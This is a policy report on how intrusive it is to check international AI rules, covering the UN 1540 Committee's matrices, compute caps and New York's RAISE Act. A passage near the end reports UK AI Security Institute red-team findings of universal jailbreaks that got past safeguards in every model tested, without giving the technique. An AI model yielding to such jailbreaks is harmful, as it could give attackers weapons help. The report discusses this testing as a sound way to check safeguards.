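# How intrusive it is to check AI misuse rules and limits on frontier AI development

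## What are the two kinds of rule, and what makes a check intrusive?

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit what private people do with the technology or how far anyone may develop it. States that want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon can promise one another to ban such acts and enforce the ban at home. An official at the United Nations in New York can check that promise by reading a state's criminal code to find the article that makes the act a crime. States that fear the most capable AI systems themselves can agree to cap their development. A criminal code reveals little about whether a government keeps to a cap, so the check would probably end with a foreign inspector asking to enter a data center, a building full of computers.

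The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee already provides a model for the desk work. It tracks how states carry out a 2004 resolution that requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. Its experts fill in a table for each state, called a matrix, mostly from the state's own reports, according to the committee's *1540 Matrices*. Treaty inspections of data centers, by contrast, are still only a proposal.

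### Whom the rules bind

A misuse rule obliges a state to stop private actors from using AI to cause serious harm, such as an attack with a pathogen or on a computer network. It follows the pattern of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires states to give no support to non-State actors who seek weapons of mass destruction, to adopt and enforce laws against them, and to set up domestic controls. According to the UN 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, those controls include accounting for sensitive materials, guarding them, and policing borders and exports. Each state may choose which materials to control.

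Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which excludes government laboratories. Separate treaties restrain states' own weapons programs, but an AI misuse rule modeled on 1540 would not, by itself, limit what a ministry could train.

A frontier development limit caps the training of the most capable AI systems or sets conditions on it, whoever trains them. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a strict version, a treaty with a global cap on computing power for advanced AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a less strict version. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply computing power would verify the notice before granting access.

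Misuse rules and development limits differ in who might cheat, though a state would carry out either one largely through national law. Under a misuse rule, the government polices others. It may do this badly or carelessly, but it usually has no wish to see a terrorist group succeed. Under a development limit, the government itself might also cheat. Major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, and a government with that view has a motive to exceed the limit in secret or let a favored company do so. A cap that applies to companies but exempts government laboratories falls between the two, because it restrains development but leaves out the actor that other states may fear most.

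### What there is to check

Training produces an AI model. To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers usually follow them with further rounds of training, either on chosen examples or by having the model try tasks and rewarding good results. Anyone drafting a limit on "a training run" has to decide whether those later rounds count.

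A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having the training data or repeating the training. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who could copy the weights could take away a model that the developer had spent a great deal of money to train.

Inference is running a finished model, as when a user types a question and the model produces an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, though a popular service needs large data centers to answer all its users. Misuse mostly happens during inference, because a criminal who wants help with an attack needs a working model but doesn't need to build one. Development limits apply earlier, during training.

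AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and the same chips can often handle both training and inference. They are the main reason outside checks on development are conceivable, because they are physical objects that outsiders can count and sellers can withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

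A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb estimates this total for a language model as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments used in training. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the job in about seventeen days. Someone who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can also calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run there.

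A compute threshold is a total amount of computation, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. It is a proxy for what the model can do, which is what worries states. The proxy is attractive partly because states cannot yet check the model itself directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to other parties.

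### Checking, judging and enforcing

Compliance checking is any procedure by which outsiders learn whether a state keeps a rule. Ruling on what they learn and acting on it are separate powers. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, a study of the authority states give to international bodies, Bradley and Kelley (2008) observe that some monitoring bodies may only collect and distribute information, while others may also declare whether a state complies.

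The International Court of Justice issues binding judgments in disputes between states but has no direct means to enforce them. A winning state can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but the Council had never done so when Bradley and Kelley wrote. The UN's 1540 Committee has even less power. It does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations, and it describes its matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance".

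*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether other states are complying. Under an AI agreement, then, inspectors could gather the facts and leave each government to judge compliance for itself. Such a check might still be deeply intrusive, because what it exposes does not depend on whether a court rules on the findings. Hardware could also combine checking with enforcement, since some designs for future chips would both report a computation that breaks a rule and block it.

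### Six dimensions of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how far a check reaches into a state's territory, facilities and secrets, and how little say the state has over when and where it happens. Bradley and Kelley place monitoring on a range from voluntary reporting to mandatory on-site inspection. This range is useful, but it combines consent and location in a single scale, so it isn't obvious whether a compulsory questionnaire or a visit by invitation ranks as more intrusive. Six separate dimensions allow a finer comparison.

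| Dimension | Least intrusive | In between | Most intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Laws and reports | Hardware, such as chips and power use | Code and model weights |
| Where they examine it | At a desk abroad | At a neutral site, or through remote devices | Inside the state's own facilities |
| Who examines it | A body in which the state has a strong voice | International staff | Inspectors from a rival state |
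| What triggers the check | The state's invitation | A routine schedule | Another party's suspicion |
| How often it happens | Once | At intervals | Continuously |
| Who keeps the information | The state itself | The inspecting body, in confidence | Other governments or the public |

The order in the first row is only approximate. Code and weights are major trade secrets, but a count of chips can be sensitive too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", which it finds sharpest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. An adversary could use a list of a military's data centers to choose targets.

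Who does the examining matters differently to different states, because some have more control over the same inspectors than others. A government has more control if it sits on the supervising board, pays much of the budget or can block a decision. The 1540 Committee consists of the fifteen current members of the Security Council, so the permanent members always sit on the committee when it approves their own matrices. Most other states are usually not on the committee when it approves theirs. AI rivals may find that no examiner suits them all, and hardware devices appeal partly because they might reduce the need for a human auditor whom all sides trust.

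A check prompted by suspicion can be mild. In 2005, after allegations that the US Central Intelligence Agency ran secret detention centers in Europe, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe sent a questionnaire to the forty-five states in the European Convention on Human Rights. The allegations were very serious, but the check was only a letter. A routine check can be more burdensome in practice. For example, a power meter at a data center implies no accusation, but it can send readings every minute of the year without further permission after the first day.

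A check that reaches deep into a developer's systems can be less intrusive if it limits the information the inspector takes away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer and an evaluator agree on a piece of code, then the developer privately feeds in the model and the evaluator privately feeds in the test questions. The test runs on the model itself, but neither side learns anything beyond the final score. The Board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker, so a cautious government would still see some risk to the weights.

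### What a state gives up

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions, wrote in 2000 about the "sovereignty costs" of binding international law. In the passage that Bradley and Kelley quote, these range from a different outcome on a particular issue, to a loss of authority over decisions in a whole field, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty". For AI, a state at the low end might have to criminalize something it would have left legal. Further up, an international body might set the compute threshold and revise it over the state's objection. Giving foreign inspectors a right to enter a defense laboratory would be near the top.

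That account is about authority, but a state can keep all its powers and still lose a secret. For AI, the loss of sovereignty from a rule and its checks must therefore include any loss of control over decisions, territory or secrets.

The word "cost" is open to dispute. Hathaway (2008) summarizes the complaint of critics known as the New Sovereigntists, who hold that modern international law transfers authority from domestic lawmakers to foreign states and organizations. Bradley and Kelley find the term "sovereignty costs" potentially misleading, because the capacity to make binding agreements is itself an attribute of sovereignty, and because cooperation can give a state more control over what crosses its borders. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks from abroad would gain such control if its neighbors policed their own territory. This gain does not cancel the loss of authority,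 but it helps explain why a state might accept that loss.

Two parts of the loss should be considered separately. The first, the rule-making loss, occurs when others have a hand in a state's rules. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, breaks legal commitments down into obligation (how strictly they bind), precision (how exactly they define the required conduct) and delegation (how much authority over them goes to third parties). Bradley and Kelley think the rule-making loss is likely to be greatest where a body can make binding law without each state's ratification, or where a court's decisions take direct effect in domestic law. The second, the access loss, occurs when a state lets others inspect. It includes the presence of outsiders on the state's soil and whatever they learn there, even if it is unrelated to the rule.

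Resolution 1540 intrudes heavily on states' lawmaking but requires little access to check. The Security Council required every state to outlaw certain acts domestically, regardless of which treaties it had joined. States still draft their own statutes, which makes the requirement less intrusive. The committee works from documents and publishes a state's matrix only with that state's consent.

The convention that bans anti-personnel landmines can produce the opposite mix, an undemanding rule with an intrusive check. A country that never wanted mines gives up nothing it valued by accepting the ban. But if a majority of the member states present and voting authorizes a fact-finding mission, the country must, within some limits, give the mission access to all areas and installations under its control.

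How much freedom a limit takes away depends on what a state would otherwise have done. Bradley and Kelley illustrate this with nuclear weapons: delegating the same authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, restricts Iran far more than the Dominican Republic, which has neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. A limit on AI training could put many governments in a position similar to the Dominican Republic's. A government with large data centers and no plan to exceed a compute cap would give up little freedom by signing. It would still have to show that it stayed below the cap, probably by letting someone count its chips or find out what they were doing. Raising the cap would restrict governments even less but leave much of that inspection in place. Better measuring devices could reduce what inspectors see without loosening the rule.

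## How does the 1540 Committee check states, and what does it miss?

In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network whose sales supported other countries' nuclear programs. The treaties of the time dealt mainly with governments, which left gaps that private dealers could exploit. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the case heightened concern that private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were supplying countries that sought weapons of mass destruction. Governments had also feared since the attacks of September 2001 that terrorists would get such weapons. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state. The resolution set up the 1540 Committee for no more than two years,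 but the Council has kept extending the committee's mandate, most recently until November 2032.

### What the resolution requires

The first three numbered paragraphs of Resolution 1540 contain its core binding obligations. States must deny support to non-State actors, outlaw their work on weapons of mass destruction, and control the materials for that work. The first two paragraphs also cover missiles and other systems that deliver the weapons. The laws required by paragraph 2 must cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who finances the work.

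The export controls in paragraph 3 also cover a shipment's financing, transport and final user, and states must set penalties for violations. In the Arms Control Association's *Nearly at the Brink*, Richard Cupitt, who served as an expert with the committee from 2005 to 2012, puts the total at more than 200 binding obligations for each state.

Many of these obligations are loosely worded. The resolution asks for "appropriate effective" laws without defining either word, and the Stimson Center notes that countries differ over what is appropriate. Peru complained during the drafting that the lack of a specific list of materials to control could lead to conflicting interpretations. An expert reading a statute in New York therefore has no fixed standard to judge it by.

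Resolution 1540 requires states to pass laws but only asks them to report to the committee. In the first three paragraphs, the UN Security Council "decides" what states shall do, which is binding language. In paragraph 4, it only "calls upon" them to send a first report within six months, and Cupitt describes the later reminders as nonbinding too. A government that has never reported has therefore not broken a duty by staying silent, though it may have broken its duty to pass laws.

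### How the committee builds a state's file

A state's file starts with its national report, which lists the laws and measures the government has adopted or plans to adopt. Several ministries usually have to contribute, since one may license exports while another regulates laboratories. The committee's Group of Experts, which has nine posts, then sorts the material into a table called the state's matrix. Each field covers one requirement of the resolution, such as a ban on producing a type of weapon.

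The experts may add information that a state's report left out, within narrow limits. At first the committee used only what a state had told it directly. According to Cupitt, it began accepting other information after it became clear that almost all states were leaving out many of their relevant laws. Even then, he writes, it accepted only what a state had made public about itself, for example in an official gazette, or had reported to an international organization that published it. Under that rule, the experts could not use a newspaper investigation into an unguarded laboratory.

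The committee then sends the draft matrix to the state, which can comment and add information. Once the state agrees to the contents, the committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it on its own website. The state being checked also supplies most of the evidence.

The UN 1540 Committee allows four possible entries in certain fields. The examples in this table are invented.

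| Entry | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The committee has found evidence of a relevant measure | The state cites an article of its customs law that requires a license to export dangerous pathogens |
| ? | The references may be incomplete or beside the point | The state cites a public health act that never mentions exports |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities | The field concerns the protection of nuclear material, and the state has bound itself to a declaration that it has none |
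| Blank | The committee has too little information for an X or a ? | The report does not discuss exports, and the experts have found no published law |

A state may have a good law that it never mentioned, so a blank in its matrix does not prove that the law is missing. The committee warns that an X shows only that it found evidence of some relevant measure, which may fall short of what the resolution requires. The UN therefore says that the matrices do not measure compliance.

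A state can earn an X while falling far short of compliance. For example, a country could earn one for making it a crime to possess a biological weapon, even if it has never trained a police officer to recognize such a weapon and has no list of the laboratories that store dangerous pathogens. Paragraph 2 requires states to enforce their laws as well as adopt them, but the matrix doesn't measure how well they enforce them.

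### What the record contains

Most states have reported to the committee. Its first comprehensive report, in 2006, covered 129 states. By 2011, all but 24 UN members had sent a first report. In March 2022, the United Nations recorded that Mozambique's first report had brought the total to 185 of 193 members.

The count was still 185 in March 2026. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) says the committee wrote to the eight missing states in June 2024 and met with several of them. The committee wrote to them again in September 2025.

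Many of the files are probably out of date. By August 2025 states had submitted 539 reports, fewer than three per reporting state in twenty-one years. Only two states had sent additional information since March 2024. Liberia's latest report dates from 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The experts can look up newer laws that a government has published, but a change in how officials apply a law may never be recorded in the file.

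The committee also adds up the data from the matrices in periodic comprehensive reviews. When Cupitt wrote in 2012, its reports gave only worldwide totals, such as the number of states with a measure against producing a certain weapon, and did not single out states or regions. By then, the committee had found that most states still had taken no relevant measures to meet some of their obligations.

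Such totals show how often the committee found evidence of a measure, not how many states comply. They also don't reflect how much each gap matters. A missing rule on chemical storage may be harmless in a country without a chemical industry but dangerous in one with hundreds of plants.

Changes between reviews are also hard to interpret. A higher total could mean that states passed new laws, that they reported old ones more fully, or that the experts searched harder. The committee also approved new matrix templates in 2013 and 2017 that were meant to have fewer fields, so comparisons across those dates need care.

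The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. The committee has started updating the matrices for the review and has asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026. The United Kingdom, a permanent member of the Council, plans to use the review for a "full refresh" of its own matrix, according to its representative.

### What the check leaves out

The committee has no inspectors. Its members and experts visit a country only when the government invites them, usually to help it. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reports visits to four states in the year before November 2025 to work on voluntary action plans, in which governments set out how they intend to carry out the resolution. At four a year, the committee would need about forty-eight years to visit every UN member once. The experts cannot speed this up because, as the Stimson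 Center points out, they have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted.

The committee's budget would limit its checks even if governments gave it access. Cupitt estimates that a thorough assessment of one country's export controls, including work in that country, can cost more than $100,000. At $100,000 each, assessing all 193 UN member states once would cost $19.3 million, about six times the committee's 2011 budget, and would cover only one part of the resolution. Staffing has also been unsteady. The number of experts fell from eight to two between April 2011 and mid-2012, and in March 2026 six of the nine posts were filled.

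The committee also cannot tell a government which gap to close first. All parts of the resolution nominally carry equal weight, and the Stimson Center finds that the committee has no systematic way to assess risk. A small country with a busy port and no nuclear material gets a list of blanks that does not mark a missing export law as more urgent than anything else. The center writes that, in practice, priorities depend on what a government cares about and where it can most easily find help.

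The committee's largest omission is the conduct of the people the resolution is meant to stop. In April 2004 Pakistan's representative told the Council that his country had recently detected and dismantled a proliferation network involving its own nationals. A table of Pakistani laws would hardly have alerted outsiders to that network, since smugglers do not tell the government what they are doing. Resolution 1540 leaves the search for smugglers to each country's police and customs officers, and the committee has no independent way to learn how hard those officers look.

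### The quarrel over who makes the rules

Before the committee existed, India and Pakistan called the draft resolution "intrusive", according to *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation* (Varadarajan, 2004). No one had proposed to inspect their laboratories, but they objected that the Council would compel states to pass domestic laws, which they said it had no right to do.

States normally take on duties of this kind by choosing to join a negotiated treaty, but a Chapter VII resolution binds them without that choice. India's ambassador, Nambiar (2004), objected to this the day before the vote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*. He generally supported the draft's aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists, but wrote that the Council was assuming legislative and treaty-making powers that the UN Charter did not envisage. He added that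 India would not accept "externally prescribed norms or standards" on matters for its Parliament where they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty.

Other governments shared parts of this view. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, a summary of the open debate on 22 April 2004, records South Africa's warning that it would be "unjust and unsustainable" for the Council to take on far-reaching power to make global law. South Africa also objected that the draft covered only non-State actors and ignored the danger from states that spread such weapons. Brazil wanted wording that respected the independence of national congresses.

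The complaint was sharper because of who was making the rules. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers with a veto, had first worked on the text in what Pakistan called "restricted consultations", according to the UN Security Council's record of the vote. RFE/RL reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that a body in which five nuclear-armed states could block any action was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation. India objected that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor them, and asked who would monitor the monitors.

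The sponsors answered that the threat was urgent and that only the Council could act fast enough. France argued that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and measures. The British representative said that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision, and the American representative said the draft was "not about enforcement". Spain, a co-sponsor, acknowledged that the Council was legislating for the whole international community and said it should therefore act by consensus.

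As critics feared, states acquired binding duties that their parliaments had never approved. But the other side also had a point, because states still wrote the laws themselves. *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by the Pakistan Mission to the UN, shows that Pakistan voted for the resolution after three rounds of revision but still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

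The Council probably kept the check light partly to secure agreement. In Cupitt's account, it took care not to usurp national sovereignty and gave the committee no mandate to assess compliance or impose sanctions. According to the UN Security Council's record of the debate, New Zealand's ambassador had warned that it was "very hard" to set up a comprehensive framework for verification and compliance through a Council resolution, and he urged states to start work on treaties instead.

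The objection to Council lawmaking then faded. By 2012 states rarely questioned the resolution's legitimacy when they had a formal chance to, and almost all had voted to support it in at least one international body. In February 2026 the Indian government and the UN disarmament office trained more than twenty officials from nine countries in how to carry out the resolution and control sensitive trade.

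### The quarrel over who controls the experts

Governments disagree about how freely the Group of Experts may work. The group's proposals need the committee's approval under a no-objection procedure, so any one of the fifteen members can block them. The United States wants less committee oversight of the group, while Russia wants to keep the group under strict direction, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work.

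The dispute became public at a Council meeting in August 2025, which the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* summarizes. Russia's delegate said that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs, and that giving the committee functions of "control and oversight" was unacceptable. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from conferences and training events, especially those sponsored by Western countries or dealing with sensitive topics such as making synthetic pathogens. Britain also complained that some members' objections had kept the experts from events.

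The committee failed to agree on its yearly program of work for 2025, even after revising the draft six times. The United States blamed China, accusing it of spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade, and China rejected the charge. The committee agreed on the 2026 program after a single draft with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who works on the committee's business, told UNODA that this was partly because the draft deliberately avoided areas likely to cause disagreement.

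These disputes were about attendance at seminars and the wording of a work plan. No expert was asking to enter a weapons laboratory or read a secret file. The 1540 system requires little access compared with other checks, yet governments resisted it, first over who had the right to make the rules and later over who directed the staff. A check on AI misuse that relied only on documents would be just as open to both objections. Russia has already objected to bringing "digital development and information security" into the committee's work, so a proposal to add AI to its mandate would probably meet opposition.

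Intrusiveness is only part of the quarrel. Russia and the Western members were already in open conflict over the war in Ukraine, and China's dispute with the United States was about trade. If Council members were on better terms, the same experts with the same powers might travel without objection. But when a committee needs every member's consent, each member can easily obstruct the others, whatever the dispute is about.

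### Do dialogue and assistance work?

Defenders of the committee think critics misunderstand its job. They argue that few governments want terrorists to have chemical weapons, but many lack the lawyers, money or attention to do much to prevent it, and a visit from accusers would only make these governments defensive. They think the committee achieves more by asking states questions and finding them help than it would by grading them.

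The reporting process can change how a government works. Cupitt observes that officials from different agencies often have to meet for the first time to prepare a thorough report, and that some countries create permanent bodies for the purpose. In April 2026, for example, more than forty participants from nearly twenty Costa Rican ministries and institutions worked together on the country's action plan, with help from the UN and the Organization of American States and money from Germany.

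There is fairly good evidence that contact with the committee leads states to submit paperwork. More than fifty states that the 2006 report did not cover have since sent a first report, without any threat of sanctions. At the committee's 2016 review, an expert named Rosenthal said that visits had clearly spurred governments to submit reports and write action plans (1540 Committee, *Summary record of the 74th meeting*, 2016). He also reported a correlation between how often a state took part in events and how far it had implemented the resolution.

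That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government that already takes the subject seriously is more likely to attend seminars and to pass the laws, even if the seminars achieve nothing. Visits have the same problem, because the committee goes only where it is invited. A fairer test would compare similar states with and without a visit, before and after, but the record of the meeting contains no such comparison. Rosenthal was also arguing for his own group, since he went on to ask for the power and resources to organize its own events. Morocco and New Zealand also wanted the experts to take more initiative.

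In November 2025, 46 states and 20 organizations were offering assistance, but only five new requests had come in that year, so the supply of help does not seem to be the main limit. Since 2007, 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's membership, have written an action plan. The officials governments name as contacts for the committee are often unsure what to do. The Stimson Center reports that a 2020 survey reached 105 of them and got 34 replies, many from people who found reporting difficult or did not understand their role.

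Some help has also been slow to arrive. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider a voluntary technical guide for states. The committee approved its first one, on export controls, in 2025.

Claims about new laws need a different test, because a government can submit a report without changing anything. For example, every state has had a binding duty to maintain export controls since 2004. By March 2026, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, had enacted national export control legislation. UNODA presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, and it may well be, but the other five had not enacted such legislation almost twenty-two years after the duty took effect.

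It is hard to tell how many of the six acted because of the committee. A country may adopt export controls to satisfy a treaty, a trading partner or a foreign investor, and then list the law in its next report to the committee. The matrix would show the same X whatever the reason. There is even less evidence about enforcement, because the committee does not collect information on how often customs officers open containers or prosecutors bring cases. Its methods may have improved both lawmaking and enforcement, but its records are not enough to confirm this.

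## Could rules against AI misuse be checked from reports and laws?

No UN committee keeps a matrix on AI misuse, but scholars have proposed rules that such a committee could try to check. Some of the proposals come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has held with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of the two delegations, Kyle Chan proposes that the American and Chinese governments agree on shared safeguards, so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models have weaker restrictions on help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also wants the governments to exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up hotlines for emergencies, such as a terrorist attack disguised as the work of the other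 country.

The United States and China could each test a hotline by calling it, and could try out the other's safeguards on publicly available models. Information sharing would be much harder to check, because neither would have much way of knowing whether the other had passed on everything it knew about a group of hackers. Chan's list of things to share includes examples of what people typed into a model and who they might be. Intelligence services may be reluctant to hand over such details if doing so would reveal how they got them.

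### Why rivals might agree

Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the same collection, argues that misuse is a more promising subject for the two rivals than military or economic affairs. Zheng says the objective is to keep non-state actors away from the most dangerous capabilities, "not to constrain each other's AI development". Both countries face AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, so they share an interest in preventing misuse.

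If Zheng is right, light checks might be enough. Neither government is likely to want terrorists to succeed, so each may settle for reading the other's laws.

But restricting third parties can overlap with restricting each other. Under the definition in Resolution 1540, a private company would normally count as a non-State actor, and private companies build most of the leading models. Zheng also wants to restrict "enabling inputs", which could include chips and cloud services. If an American rule kept such inputs from suspicious foreign customers, Beijing could see it as one more export control. Qi Haotian, another contributor, warns against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, partly because they could raise barriers for poorer countries.

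Michael O'Hanlon doubts that governments can control AI as easily as they control nuclear technology. He points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier, and that a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention has been hard to find. His point applies most strongly to misuse, since a criminal may need only an ordinary computer and an account with an AI company, and less to training the largest models, which takes buildings full of chips. O'Hanlon thinks some measures could still help, such as screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA, but only if the major powers work toward the same goal.

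### Would Resolution 1540 stretch to cover AI?

The 1540 Committee is an obvious candidate to check a misuse rule, since it already reads states' laws. In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) calls for expanding Resolution 1540 to deal with AI's role in developing, spreading and misusing weapons of mass destruction.

Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution's present wording does not cover AI. She rejects some commentators' attempts to fit AI under its references to "means of delivery", on the grounds that AI can improve a delivery system but does not itself carry a nuclear, chemical or biological agent. She also argues that AI does not fall under "related materials", because states have always taken that phrase to mean things like toxins, chemical precursors and specialized equipment.

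The size of the gap depends on the kind of misuse. Nicolini is mainly concerned with weapons that use AI, such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human intervention. (A UN panel reported this, but others contest it.) A drone armed with explosives is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, so Resolution 1540 does not apply to it. But a terrorist who made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would already be committing the crime that paragraph 2 requires every state to outlaw. In that case, the only thing missing from the resolution is a duty to control the chatbot.

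Nicolini sees two ways to close the gap. The Security Council could amend the resolution and widen the committee's mandate. This would build on duties that states already understand, but technologically advanced states would probably resist it. Or the Council could adopt a new resolution on emerging technologies, which might take years to negotiate. Either way, she thinks monitoring would need new tools, including software audits and oversight of access to cloud computing.

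Neither option seems likely soon. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all Council members at the time, issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025 that took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center attributes the careful language to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

### An AI matrix for New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a good test of how much a committee could check from documents alone. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains several duties that a misuse rule might include. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. OpenAI and Anthropic are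 among the companies that must register through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The matrix below uses the 1540 Committee's symbols, but its fields and entries are only an illustration. They are based on the Act's text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A real matrix would cover the whole United States and draw on federal law and other states' laws too.

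| Field | Entry | What the RAISE Act provides | Where a checker would have to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal offense | Blank | No crime of using AI for an attack | The legal text |
| Safeguards against weapons assistance | X | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks | Tests on public models |
| Security of model weights | X | The plan must cover the protection of unreleased weights | Inside the developer's premises and systems |
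| Customer checks by cloud providers | Blank | No such duty | The legal text for the duty, the provider's records for the practice |
| Openly released weights | ? | A transparency report is due on release, but no rule deals specifically with open weights | The legal text for the rule, the internet for releases, and tests on a downloaded copy |
| Incident reporting | X | Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The legal text for the duty, the developer's internal records for missing reports |
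| Penalties | X | Civil fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The legal text for the amounts, court records for their use |

### What the legal text settles

A lawyer in another country can establish by reading the RAISE Act that it creates no criminal offense and places no duty on cloud providers, and can also find the amounts of the fines. The Act regulates developers and does not punish a person who asks a model for help with a weapon. Federal law partly fills that gap because it already makes developing a biological weapon a crime.

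But an X can hide how weak a provision is. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue would be fined at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section that sets these fines mentions only large ones. California's and New York's laws would both get an X, even though California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, according to Infobae, which is five times as long as New York's usual limit.

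The definitions matter even more. Chan singles out tools for engineering proteins and designing viral vectors (viruses modified to carry genes into cells) as especially risky if misused. The RAISE Act covers only models "designed for generality of output", so a specialized biology tool would probably fall outside it, as would the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier training example, whose training takes only about a seventeenth of the threshold. The Act also appears to leave out government laboratories, as Resolution 1540 does, because it defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body.

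A careful reader with legal skill could find all of these limits through desk research, without access to anyone's territory or secrets. Recording them would take a matrix with room for more than a symbol in each cell.

### What outsiders can test

The Act's main protection against weapons assistance is a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that each large developer must write and follow. The plan must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it reduces the danger. The risks the Act covers include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the help could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so a company could publish an excellent framework, follow it and still sell a model whose safeguards fail.

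The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether its experts can get past the safeguards of leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found at least one "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. The findings draw on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

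In the same tests, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, Computer Weekly reported, though protection still varied widely between companies. Several hours of expert work may well deter an amateur, but it would hardly stop a patient, skilled group, which would need to succeed only once. However, getting past a safeguard is a long way from having a working weapon. The report came out in December 2025, so it does not cover models released since.

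Such tests are attractive for compliance checking because they require so little from the state being checked. A foreign institute can buy the same access to a public model as any other customer, and it doesn't need a visa or access to the weights. It can learn far more about the safeguards this way than from the law that requires them, without learning anything about the country's military or data centers.

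Testing by outsiders has limits. Testers can show that a safeguard can fail, but if they don't get past it, they may only have run out of time or ideas. Developers change their models often, so a result can soon be out of date. A company might also mistake the testers for real criminals and close their accounts. Outsiders have nothing to test if a developer uses a model only internally or offers it only to selected customers. For internal use, the RAISE Act again relies on the developer, which must normally send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months.

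A failed safeguard does not prove that anyone broke the rule. The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, and no sensible company would promise in that framework that its safeguards can never fail. States that wanted to use tests as evidence of violations would first have to negotiate a standard, such as how many hours safeguards should withstand skilled testers.

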